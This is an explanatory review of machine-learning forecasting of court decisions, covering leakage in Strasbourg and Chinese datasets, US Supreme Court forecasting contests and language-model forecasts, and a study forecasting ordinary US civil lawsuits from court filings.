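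The final text is slightly longer than the communicated case, but length does not seem to explain why it is so much easier to classify. When the researchers trimmed it to the length of the communicated case, the support vector machine did about as well as before. They concluded that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. The phrases that counted most in the final texts were also longer, about 2.5 words on average against 1.4 in the communicated cases, which would fit a model that had picked up the Court's stock formulas. Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, whereas the final text includes the government's reply, and some of the gap must come from that. The distinction makes no difference to a lawyer who needs a forecast now, since the government's reply and the Court's wording both come later.

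Predictions based on the communicated case still use information that someone deciding whether to apply to Strasbourg doesn't have. The Court's own staff draft the document in a uniform style, and its questions hint at how the Court sees the complaint.

### How common the flaw is

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers in English, published between 2014 and August 2023, whose authors said they were predicting court decisions. They found that 12, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those worked from text. They couldn't assess three more because the data were private. The 12 suitable papers reported scores between 56% and 79%, while scores in the wider literature include 99% for French courts and 98% for Strasbourg.

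These ranges cover different courts with different base rates, so the gap between them doesn't measure the flaw. The paired Strasbourg test measures it better. The review shows how rarely anyone had attempted the harder task.

Part of the trouble is vocabulary. In machine learning, a "prediction" is whatever label a model gives to an item it hasn't seen, even if the item is a judgment from 1998. Lawyers think of a prediction as being about the future. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, proposed three names to replace the one:

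- Outcome identification means finding the result in the full text of a judgment, which states it somewhere.
- Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by result after taking out the passages that state it.
- Outcome forecasting means estimating a future decision from information that exists before the court makes it.

Aletras and his colleagues meant to do categorisation, but according to Medvedeva and colleagues, their data still contained some of the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome, so part of the task was identification. An earlier study by Medvedeva's group had already corrected this and extended the work to nine articles of the Convention, with an average accuracy of 75%.

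A researcher can still train a forecasting model on old judgments, which may contain useful patterns, but Medvedeva and McBride insist that the test use only material from before the decision. They suggest that the safest test is to record forecasts for pending cases and wait for the court to rule. They also want researchers to say who would use the system and at what stage, because an applicant, a law firm and a judge have different documents. ADELE, an academic project on Italian and Bulgarian tax cases, is a cautionary example. Its public website lets visitors type in their own claims and get a prediction, although nobody trained or tested the system on claims written by litigants.

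Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, see the same error across many sciences. This error, generally called leakage, occurs when information about the answer gets into the material on which a model is tested. They hold that an evaluation should match the intended use. They consider court forecasting particularly hard to evaluate because much of what decides a case, such as missing documents or the judge's reading of an argument, isn't in the data.

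### Labels that the parties already know

The task can be too easy even when the judgments are labelled correctly. In a popular version of the Strasbourg task, the model gets the facts and must name the articles the Court found violated. An article without a violation is labelled "no", whether the applicant complained about it and lost or never mentioned it. The model can then predict most of the "no" labels without any legal judgment, because telling a prison case from a censorship case is enough to rule out most of the Convention.

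Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, separated rejected complaints from those that were never made. A standard model had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 for violations but only 10 for rejected complaints, slightly below the 11 achieved by random guessing. A new model that first estimated what the applicant had claimed raised the score for rejected complaints to 24. Even that is too low to give a government lawyer a useful forecast of which complaints will fail.

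The same problem affects the large Chinese literature, which accounts for 78 of the 171 papers in the 2023 review. China has put millions of judgments online, and CAIL2018, a dataset from 2018, contains more than two million criminal cases. Models are usually given the facts and have to name the offence, the article of the criminal code and the length of the prison sentence. The facts come from the judgments, which didn't exist before the court decided, and Medvedeva and McBride conclude that CAIL2018 is of little or no help for forecasting. Naming the offence is also of little use to a defence lawyer, who already knows the charge by the time a case reaches court. The court can convict of a different offence, but a score over all cases hardly measures whether a model can identify when that happens. The defendant would want to know the sentence, and to find out whether a model can forecast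 it, researchers would have to test the model on the indictment and the evidence file.

### What language models changed

Large language models can process a long judgment without a list of phrases and need little or no training on labelled cases, but the design of the experiments has changed less. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes the aim of judgment prediction as forecasting and credits the new methods with "transformative potential". Shao and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet Law*, name LexGLUE among the benchmarks that laid the groundwork for the field, although its Strasbourg tasks use facts from finished judgments. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), a study of Czech family law, mentions that GPT-3 beat earlier methods on Chinese criminal cases without special training. It lists low scores, scarce and unbalanced data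 and labelling errors as the remaining obstacles, but researchers could overcome all of these and still be classifying old judgments.

Some studies have tried to fix the design. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) tests models including GPT-3.5 on Indian cases, and gives them only the facts, statutes, precedents and arguments a judge would have when the case comes up for decision. This is better than including the court's reasoning. But if the facts and precedents come from the judgment, they are still the ones the judge thought worth mentioning.

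The most careful recent attempt deals with a British version of the company lawyer's problem. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) collects cases for outcome prediction from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears claims for unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. The first version had one result per case. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) criticises such labels because they often reduce a dispute to whether a party won. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a version with a label for each claim, since an employee can win her claim for holiday pay and lose her claim for discrimination.

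*AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* (Steffek, 2026) reports a direct check for leakage, where the description of the facts gives the outcome away. The dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, with the facts of each case condensed to an average of about 80 words or word fragments. Experts labelled the 1,128 test claims by hand and found leakage in 289 (26%). The models had learned shortcuts, associating the phrase "claimant failed to" with a loss and "unauthorised deduction from" with a win.

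"Claimant failed to" usually introduces a finding by the tribunal, so it leaks the result. "Unauthorised deduction from wages" is the legal name of a type of claim, and the employee writes it on the form when she sues. If such claims succeed more often than others, a model that relies on the phrase is using a base rate, which is crude but legitimate in a forecast. A researcher who deletes every phrase that correlates with the result will remove some legitimate evidence along with the leaks.

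Steffek concludes that shortcut learning can be remedied, and a cleaned test should measure classification more fairly. It still wouldn't show how well a model performs on the employee's claim form and the employer's response. The 26% also includes only what an expert could see. A tribunal that disbelieved a witness may leave her story out of the judgment, and annotators can't mark omitted text.

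Language models add another kind of leak, because they are trained on text from the web, where courts publish their judgments. A model may therefore have been trained on the judgment it has to "predict". Kapoor and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, released in 2023, solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old solutions. Removing the result from a judgment doesn't help if the model can still retrieve it from the names and dates. Having models predict pending cases, then waiting for the rulings, would solve this problem along with the others.

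### Uses for classification

Classification is still useful for tasks where the judgment is the right text to work from. The commercial products depend on one of these, outcome identification, because nobody can publish a win rate without first extracting the result from each judgment. Petrova, Armour and Lukasiewicz, in *Extracting Outcomes from Appellate Decisions in US State Courts*, assembled 350,000 American decisions and had a program label 250,000 of them as affirming or reversing the lower court. The early jurimetricians could not code decisions by hand on that scale. The Council of Europe's *Semantic categorisation of judicial decisions in the case law databases with recommendations* describes related uses, such as retrieving judgments, ranking them by relevance and comparing them by topic.

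Classifiers can also bring out patterns in case law. In the 2016 study, long prison sentences counted against finding a violation of Article 3, and a state's failure to enforce its own courts' judgments counted towards a violation of Article 6. Both patterns match what specialists know about the Court, which is reassuring but also means that the method mostly found what was already known. Other patterns are harder to interpret. One topic that pointed towards a violation of Article 6 had "January", "February" and "September" among its most common words. Frequent dates may reflect slow proceedings, but a reader would have to check the cases.

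A third use is checking decisions. The US Social Security Administration has a simple model that checks draft benefits decisions for problems likely to get them sent back on appeal, such as a refusal that doesn't address one of the medical conditions claimed. Kapoor and colleagues approve of this kind of tool because all the information it needs is in the claim and the decision, so people can test it properly.

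Checking whether a court treats like cases alike is harder. The obvious method is to read the judgments that a classifier gets wrong. Aletras and colleagues found that their errors were mainly cases whose wording resembled cases with the opposite result, and some cases of that kind might be real inconsistencies. But the method relies on the judges' own descriptions of the facts. If two employees did the same thing and one judge calls it "a single lapse" while another calls it "a serious breach of trust", the classifier will correctly predict different results, and neither judgment will appear among its errors.

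## Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

A real forecast must be made before the court decides the case. The US Supreme Court has a steady supply of pending cases, with unusually good records. In recent years it has decided between 50 and 60 argued cases per term. (A term starts in October, ends the following summer and is named after the year it starts in, so the 2024 Term ended in 2025.) The same nine justices sit on nearly every case and publish how each of them voted. Before the ruling, which almost always comes by early July, anyone can read the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, where the justices question the lawyers. In nearly every case, the justices decide whether to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

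Researchers don't have to code the cases themselves, because the Supreme Court Database goes back to 1791 and has up to 240 expert-coded variables per case. The Court is still hard to predict because it mostly takes disputes in which the law could support either side, the justices influence one another, and a few dozen cases a year provide little new data.

The Court also chooses its own cases, and the justices are more likely to take one if they think the lower court got it wrong. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) counted reversals in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms. To beat the base rate, a forecast must therefore be right more often than a guess of "reverse" in every case.

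### The contest of 2002

For the 2002 Term, two political scientists and two law professors ran a contest between a simple statistical model and legal experts, which Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describe. (Later writers often call it the Ruger study, after the first author of a longer article on the same contest.)

The model used six facts about each case:

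- the federal circuit, or region, it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the party asking for a reversal
- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to build classification trees, which are short chains of questions that end in a predicted vote. Two trees were used to predict whether the Court was likely to be unanimous. If they gave no clear answer, nine more trees predicted each justice's vote. Justice O'Connor's tree, for instance, predicted a vote to reverse whenever the lower court's ruling was liberal. That term the Court heard two challenges to affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one about the law school and one about undergraduates.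 The six facts were the same in both, so the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse both times. She did so in the undergraduate case but voted to uphold the law school's programme.

The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had worked as clerks for a justice. They made forecasts only in their own fields, usually two or three experts to a case, without conferring, and they could read whatever they liked. The researchers posted all the forecasts online before oral argument. (A programming error made the model's first postings wrong, and the researchers replaced them with what the trees actually implied.)

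The model predicted 51 of 68 cases correctly, or 75%, while the experts got 101 of their 171 forecasts right, or 59%. On the votes of individual justices they were almost level, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. The experts did worse on case outcomes mostly because they predicted Justice O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, less accurately than any of her colleagues. When a case is decided 5–4, one wrong vote can be enough to make the predicted outcome wrong, whereas a forecaster can get four votes wrong in a 9–0 decision and still name the winner.

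The model's lead over the experts was smaller than 75% to 59% suggests. A client would ask several experts and go with the majority. By that count, the experts were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and evenly split in seven, which is 66% of the cases where they had a majority view. The gap between 66% and 75% could easily be due to chance. Both results also look less impressive when compared with the base rate. If the Court reverses 63% of the time, always guessing "reverse" would get about 43 of 68 cases right, a better rate than the experts' 59%. But the reversal rate varies. At the 2024 Term's rate of 73%, the same guess would get about 50 right, one fewer than the model.

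The experts clearly beat the model in cases about the powers of courts, which tend to depend on narrow points of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the question was whether the wording of a statute stopped an employer from moving a case from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. None of the six facts the model used concerned the wording of the statute. Martin and colleagues warned that another term, with other experts, might well produce a different winner.

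### Two centuries against a simple rule

The trees of 2002 worked only for those nine justices. Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would keep working as justices came and went, and tested it on every term from 1816 to 2015, about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes. They simulated forecasting by updating the model at the start of each term, using earlier terms only, and then scoring it on the new one. The model was a random forest, which grows many classification trees on different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. It predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes correctly.

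Always guessing "reverse" would have been right only about 40% of the time over that period, because for most of its history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed. A better baseline is to guess whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms. This rule uses no information about the case, and it got 67.5% of cases right. The forest beat it by less than three percentage points on cases and nearly six on votes. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the researchers chose ten terms after seeing that this length worked about best. But the forest's advantage had shrunk under Chief Justice Roberts, the most recent period and the one most relevant to lawyers today.

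One of the model's inputs was the time between argument and decision. This is informative because the fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous, but nobody knows the timing on the day of the argument. Stiglitz, whose own model is described below, reran the forest on the 2024 Term. It got 75% of cases right with the timing, but with only what was known at argument it got 73%, the same as always guessing "reverse".

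### Crowds and markets

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league in which players predict each justice's vote and can change their predictions until just before the decision. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) covers 7,284 players and 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 Terms. A simple majority of the players was right in 66.4% of cases, against 64.6% for always guessing "reverse", a difference of about eight cases over six years.

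The paper's best-known figure, 80.8%, is the score of the best of 277,201 rules for choosing and weighting players. That rule used the 22 most accurate players among those who had already predicted at least five cases, and gave the most accurate of them the most weight. Each rule relied only on the players' records up to the case being predicted, but nobody in 2011 could have known which rule would score highest. The average rule scored about 74%, which is still well above the base rate and is a fairer estimate of what a sensible person could have achieved by following players with good records.

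The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), a post on a legal blog, puts the crowd's more recent scores at 83% of cases in the 2023 Term and 76% in the 2024 Term. The seven-point fall amounts to about four of the later term's 55 cases. Interest in the league has since faded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman attributes this partly to a more predictable Court and partly to AI agents, which he considers far more accurate than the algorithm he helped to build, though he gives no scores for them. He adds that people now care less about whether the Court will affirm or reverse than about how it will rule, which none of these contests scores.

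On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. They bet more than $10 million on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the case about whether the president could use an emergency powers statute to impose tariffs. The price hardly moved when the briefs were filed. On the morning of the argument, in November 2025, the price implied about a 40% chance that the government would win. That fell as low as 18% before the other side began its argument, then settled at around 25%. The government lost in February 2026. The market moved in the right direction, but a single case can't show whether its prices are well calibrated.

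### A language model trained on the justices

Early attempts with language models were weak. Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, trained nine copies of GPT-2, one on each justice's written opinions, and had them vote on 96 cases. They got 60% right. This wasn't a forecast either, because the descriptions of the cases came from summaries that the Court publishes with its rulings.

Stiglitz had much better results in 2026. He further trained Llama 3.1, a freely available language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the justices' votes, using cases from the 2010 to 2023 Terms. For each case he collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcript. He used other language models to condense these into a structured summary of the legal issues, the practical consequences of ruling either way, and how often and how critically each justice questioned each side. The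 predictions were based on these summaries. He left out news and commentary so that the model couldn't simply repeat what human experts expected.

The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. Stiglitz combined the nine probabilities into one for the case by simulating the vote 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counting how often a majority voted to reverse.

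He tested the model on the 2024 Term, which he had kept out of the training entirely. Cases in the same term share a political climate, which the model could have picked up if he had taken the easier route of holding back random cases from all the terms. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the term began, so it can't have memorised the rulings. The summaries are a possible weak point, because hints of the results could have slipped in if any of the models that wrote them had been trained after the rulings came out.

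The table sets his results beside those of the other forecasters for the same term. He retrained the two older models himself.

| Forecaster, 2024 Term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, using what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
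| Martin and colleagues' model | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The crowd predicted justices' votes more accurately than the model did, but the model was more accurate on case outcomes. The result was similar in 2002, when the experts did slightly better than the model on votes and worse on cases. The crowd had more information, since players could read the commentary and wait for weeks after the argument before settling on a prediction.

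These percentages are based on only 56 cases, of which the Court reversed 41 and affirmed 15. The model predicted 46 correctly, five more than always guessing "reverse" would have. The whole difference comes from the nine cases in which it predicted "affirm", seven of them correctly. Coin flips in those nine cases would do at least that well about one time in eleven. If the 56 cases are treated as a sample, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%, a range that includes the crowd's score and the base rate. Stiglitz urges caution for the same reason, and he has been posting live forecasts for the 2025 Term, which will be a better test.

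His model nonetheless comes with a calibration check, which the earlier ones lacked. He sorted the predicted votes into ten bands by probability and compared the predictions in each band with the actual votes. The average gap was about six percentage points, which is good. He also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where 0 is perfect. The model scored 0.17 on votes. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time, but that score is easy to beat. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score 0.23, which the model beats by a smaller margin.

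The model was right every time it gave its prediction a probability of at least 75%. This is reassuring for a lawyer, but a perfectly calibrated model would get some of those cases wrong, so either the probabilities were too low or the perfect record was due to luck.

### What the argument gives away

Oral argument can help predict the Court's decisions, though many scholars regard it as a ceremony that changes little. Chief Justice Roberts once counted the questions in 28 cases and found that the side asked more of them lost 86% of the time. His count can't show whether the questions add anything to what a careful reader of the briefs would already expect. Stiglitz tested this by comparing a model trained with the argument to one trained on the same material without it. The model with the argument predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases correctly, compared with 70% and 71% for the model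 without it.

That is 40 correct predictions in 56 cases, one fewer than always guessing "reverse". Before oral argument, the model therefore did not help predict the winner, although it beat the base rate on individual votes. This limits its value for settlement, because the parties have already paid for nearly all of the litigation by the time of the argument.

The benefit of oral argument also varies by justice, from ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch to little or nothing for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Kirill Muzyka, a politics student without US legal training who won the 2024 season of FantasySCOTUS, told The Volokh Conspiracy that he also relies mainly on oral argument and listens for "friendly" questions that help a lawyer. He finds Sotomayor, Jackson and Alito easy to read, although the model did worst on Alito, predicting 67% of his votes correctly.

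Muzyka finds technical cases about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often arrive without firm views. Stiglitz's results by month fit this. The model got 90% of June decisions right, against 67% of those from March to May, although the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions in June and people often assume that these are the hardest to predict. Controversial cases tend to split the justices along familiar ideological lines. The model was right in eight of nine 6–3 decisions but only six of ten 7–2 decisions. It predicted only one of the six decisions in which the justices unanimously upheld the lower court's ruling. When a case gives few clues, the model predicts a reversal by default.

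Stiglitz also used the probabilities to test Priest and Klein's theory that the disputes people fight to the end are mostly close. The model's average probability of reversal was 65%. Most cases had middling probabilities, and very few looked like certain losers for either side. He reads this as largely supporting the theory, after allowing for the Court's habit of picking cases it wants to reverse. The results do support the theory, but less strongly than they appear to, because a model with no information about the cases that gave each of them 65% would also find no certain losers. Middling probabilities can therefore come from the model's lack of information as well as from close cases. The theory is also about what the parties believed when they could still have settled, whereas these probabilities were calculated from information available after the argument.

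### General-purpose models and the 2025 Term

Training a special model may no longer be necessary. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Haim and colleagues, who asked several general-purpose language models to forecast the 2023 Term. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly below that year's crowd. That term was already over, so their training data may have included the rulings.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 Term. Some of the forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but they conclude that the usual scores overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on votes came from the justices' known liberal or conservative leanings, and little came from the case itself.

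A forecaster can misunderstand what kind of case the Court is deciding and still score well. Suppose a forecaster expects the six conservative justices to vote to reverse and the three liberal justices to dissent, but all nine vote to reverse. The forecaster still gets the winner and six of the nine votes, or 67%, right. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models repeatedly made this mistake, predicting too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. For comparison, 23 decisions in the 2024 Term were unanimous and only nine were 6–3.

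All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Results for newer systems are scattered. In June 2026 the National Law Review published an experiment with three commercial legal products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location records, it asked each to simulate the decision. All three predicted a reversal in Chatrie's favour, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes* (Feldman, 2026) recounts that reporters at the argument had come away with the opposite impression. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, as Chatrie had argued. The products did better than the press in this case, but always guessing "reverse" would have done so too.

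*The Economist* has run a forecasting tool called SCOTUSbot since the summer of 2025. For the 2025 Term, it joined the forecasting site Good Judgment Open in a public contest between people and language models, Good Judgment Open's *The Economist* challenge, which closed on July 1, 2026. Public results are hard to find. The contest covered only headline cases, and if June decisions are the easiest to forecast, a good score on those would be weak evidence of accuracy on the rest of the docket. Justice Sotomayor said that AI's ability to foresee the Court's rulings "shows we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. Some of that predictability comes simply from the Court's tendency to reverse the decisions it reviews.

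### From nine justices to a county court

A lawyer with a claim in a county court has almost none of the data behind these forecasts. Each Supreme Court justice casts more than fifty public votes a term, on the same cases as eight colleagues, so a model can learn how they differ. A county judge sits alone and may have left written reasons in only a handful of comparable claims. The lawyer may not even know who the judge will be. This is also a problem in the federal appeals courts. Stiglitz notes that the appeals court in Washington, D.C., names the judges for a case about two months before the argument, while three others wait until the morning of the argument.

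The Supreme Court also decides different questions from a county court. By the time a case reaches the Supreme Court, lower courts have usually settled the facts, and the justices decide a point of law and affirm or reverse. A county court has to decide which witness to believe and how much money to award. Supreme Court forecasters can use a public transcript of the nine justices' remarks at oral argument, a month or more before the decision. County courts usually provide no such transcript, and without one Stiglitz's model predicted case outcomes no better than the base rate. Few cases settle once the Supreme Court has agreed to hear them, whereas many county court claims end before any judge rules on them.

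Some of these differences could make ordinary cases easier to forecast. The Supreme Court picks disputes on which good judges have disagreed, while a county court hears hundreds of claims for unpaid bills in which the debtor has no defence. Lower courts also decide far more cases, and they must follow precedents that the Supreme Court is free to overrule. The 82% figure for the Supreme Court could therefore be too high or too low for a county court, depending on the kind of claim, and finding out requires a test on that court's own cases.

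## Forecasts of ordinary civil lawsuits

In 2026, Lera and colleagues tested forecasts of ordinary civil lawsuits. Their random sample covered 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the federal and state courts of 12 US states, including California, Texas and New York. It included 835,190 documents, about eight per case, mostly complaints, motions, briefs and court orders. At each document, a model estimated how the case would end using only what was on the record by then, as an insurer or lawyer with a pending case would have to.

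### Three outcomes and a blind spot

The model predicts one of three outcomes: the plaintiff wins, the plaintiff loses, or the parties settle. To determine the actual outcome, the researchers had a language model read the documents that closed each case. They kept a case only if at least 60% of those documents showed the same outcome. A judgment for the plaintiff counts as a win, while a judgment for the defendant or a dismissal counts as a loss. Settlements count only if the court record mentions them.

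Under that last rule, the data record a loss when the parties settle privately and the plaintiff then drops the case. Settlements make up only 34% of the cases in the sample, about half the rate that other researchers have estimated for two federal districts.

For *Settlement as Construct* (2024), Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker trained models to read 11 million entries from federal dockets (the court's running lists of events in each case) and found that the parties had resolved about 57% of the cases themselves, in full or in part. The main official database had missed almost 40,000 of these resolutions. It allows only one ending per case, but a plaintiff may settle with one defendant and continue the case against another. For an insurer, then, a forecast of "plaintiff loss" means that a judgment against its client is unlikely, but the insurer may still have to pay a settlement.

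### Keeping later information out

Lera and colleagues took three precautions against the flaw that spoils most studies of finished judgments:

- They removed the document that ended each case, along with everything filed on or after the same date.
- When the model compares a case with earlier ones, it uses only cases that had ended before the new one began.
- They trained the model on 82,176 older cases and tested it on the 20,545 that began latest, so no case contributed documents to both groups.

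The test may still be slightly too easy. The sample contains only cases with a recorded ending, so lawsuits that began late in the period were included only if they ended fairly quickly, and quick cases are easier to forecast.

### How the model reads a case

First, a language model answers a fixed list of questions about each document. The questions cover the area of law, the parties, how much money the plaintiff wants, whether a defendant has admitted liability, and whether the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. The model can also answer that the information isn't in the document. It then writes a summary of at most 500 characters.

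The next step is to find similar cases. A program turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each new filing, it looks up the 10, 50 and 1,000 closest finished cases and records how often the plaintiff won. Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* traces this idea to the 1970s, when Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard forecast Canadian real estate tax disputes from the most similar earlier ones. Nagel could not match his 137 cases on every feature because there were too many combinations. Embeddings avoid this problem because an earlier case only needs to be close to the new one.

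The program also looks up how the judge and the law firms fared in similar cases. All of this becomes 98 features, which go into a set of boosted decision trees. Like the trees of 2002, each one is a chain of questions, here at most three deep. Boosting means building the trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by those before it. After 500 rounds, the trees together give a probability for each of the three endings.

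### How often the forecasts were right

The model predicted the correct outcome for 61% of about 140,000 test documents, while always predicting "settlement" would have been right for 45%. The 61% is not directly comparable with the 82% that Stiglitz reported for the Supreme Court, because his model chose between only two outcomes, and always predicting the more common one would have scored 73%.

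Most of the improvement came from simple information. With only the basic features, such as the court system, the area of law, the types of party and the rulings so far, the model was right 58% of the time. Adding the embeddings, the comparable cases and the records of judges and lawyers raised this by three percentage points. The win rates in comparable cases were the most important inputs to the full model, but they added little accuracy because they overlap heavily with the basic features. If most of the closest cases are car accidents that plaintiffs won, their win rate provides much the same information as the fact that the case is a car accident.

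Information about judges and law firms added little to the model once it included the other data. Alexander gives a reason to expect this of lawyers. If a lawyer's name predicts success, that may be because she is good at turning down weak cases, so her name indicates the strength of the claim. The name then adds less to a model that already includes information about the claim.

When the model forecast a plaintiff win, it was right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. It identified 84% of the documents from settled cases, but its settlement forecasts were right only 57% of the time. Some of the other 43% may have been correct in substance, because a settlement forecast counts as an error here if the case settled privately and ended in a dismissal.

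For practitioners, the most useful result is that the model's confident forecasts were usually right. Plaintiffs won 97% of the time when the model put their chance of winning above 90%, and lost 95% of the time when it put their chance of losing above 90%. About one document in twenty received such a forecast. When the model gave the plaintiff a middling chance of winning, it was right only about half the time.

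A lawyer may already know the outcome of many cases the model predicts with confidence. The model's input includes rulings on motions, so some of its confident predictions probably come after a judge has settled the main issue. Lera and colleagues also suggest that many clear cases are ones nobody seriously contests, such as those in which the defendant never responds. A lawyer doesn't need software to forecast a default judgment in a single case, but an insurer with thousands of open files might want to pick out the clear ones automatically, for instance to set reserves.

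Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others. A company therefore can't assume that a model built on one set of courts will work as well in another, even within the same country.

### Entropy as a measure of difficulty

To compare easy and hard cases, Lera and colleagues needed a number for how uncertain a forecast is. They used entropy, a measure from information theory. If the probabilities of the three endings are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the entropy is

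H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a forecast that gives the endings probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms come to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.80. A forecast that is certain of one ending has an entropy of 0, and a forecast that gives each ending one chance in three has the maximum, 1.10. A forecast of 90%, 5% and 5% scores 0.39. The average in the test was a little over 0.8, so a typical filing left about as much uncertainty as the 70–20–10 example.

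Entropy has two limitations. First, it does not reflect which outcomes are possible. An even split between the plaintiff winning and losing scores 0.69, and so does an even split between the plaintiff losing and settling, although the defendant has much more to fear from the first. Second, it measures the uncertainty of the forecast rather than of the case itself. A lawsuit's outcome may look uncertain from the court record but be easy to predict for the defendant's lawyer, who has read an email that the court has not seen.

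Lera and colleagues then checked which kinds of case had high or low entropy, holding the other characteristics constant. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much entropy typically varies between documents. A minus sign means the cases were easier to forecast.

| Type of case | Compared with | Difference in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Tort (accidents and other injuries) | Bankruptcy | −0.69 |
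| Contract | Bankruptcy | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Employment | Bankruptcy | +0.03 (could be chance) |
| Business and corporate | Bankruptcy | +0.27 |
| Intellectual property | Bankruptcy | +0.33 |
| Property and real estate | Bankruptcy | +0.37 |
| State court | Federal court | −0.21 |
| One individual as plaintiff | Corporate plaintiff | −0.28 |
| One individual as defendant | Corporate defendant | −0.21 |

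A motor insurer can therefore expect better forecasts than a company in a patent dispute, with a dismissed employee's claim falling in between. Waldfogel, however, inferred from trial and win rates that torts were more uncertain than contract and property cases. He estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that went to trial, whereas these figures cover all filed cases. Both results could be right if the easy tort claims settle and the difficult ones go to trial.

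More information helped least in the hardest cases. The researchers sorted the test documents into fifteen groups by entropy and looked at where the basic and full models disagreed. In the easiest group, the models disagreed on 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the hardest group, they disagreed on 45%, and the basic model was right slightly more often. A buyer could easily mistake the more elaborate product's different answers for more precise ones, because the extra information would seem to justify them.

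These cases may be hard to forecast because the law gives no answer or because the decisive evidence never reached the court file. Lera and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why waiting doesn't help

In the raw data, cases become less clear as they go on, with average entropy rising from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest. Lawyers usually expect the opposite, because both sides set out their positions, the judge rules on motions and evidence comes in.

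Most of this rise is a selection effect. Clear cases end early, so the documents filed in the third year come only from cases that were hard enough to last that long. When the researchers compared cases of the same final length, the rise disappeared and entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84. The cases that would last longest were already harder to forecast at their first filing. This resembles Priest and Klein's account of which disputes reach trial, except that here the filtering happens at every stage.

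The record may still contain new information that the model misses. The model leaves out exhibits, where parties attach contracts and emails. It also blends each new document with all the earlier ones before comparing the case with others, which could dilute an important late filing. A model that read the whole file more closely might do better. An average can also stay flat while some cases become clearer and others less so. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that an insurer can get a firmer estimate from a model of this kind by waiting a year.

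The settlement rate rises with uncertainty and then falls. About a quarter of the clearest tenth of documents came from cases that settled. The share climbs to more than half at low to middling entropy, then drops to about a third among the most uncertain documents. On the usual theory, the clearest cases should settle most readily because the parties have little to disagree about. Lera and colleagues suggest that in many clear cases one side offers no opposition, so the parties never bargain and the court enters a judgment or dismisses the claim.

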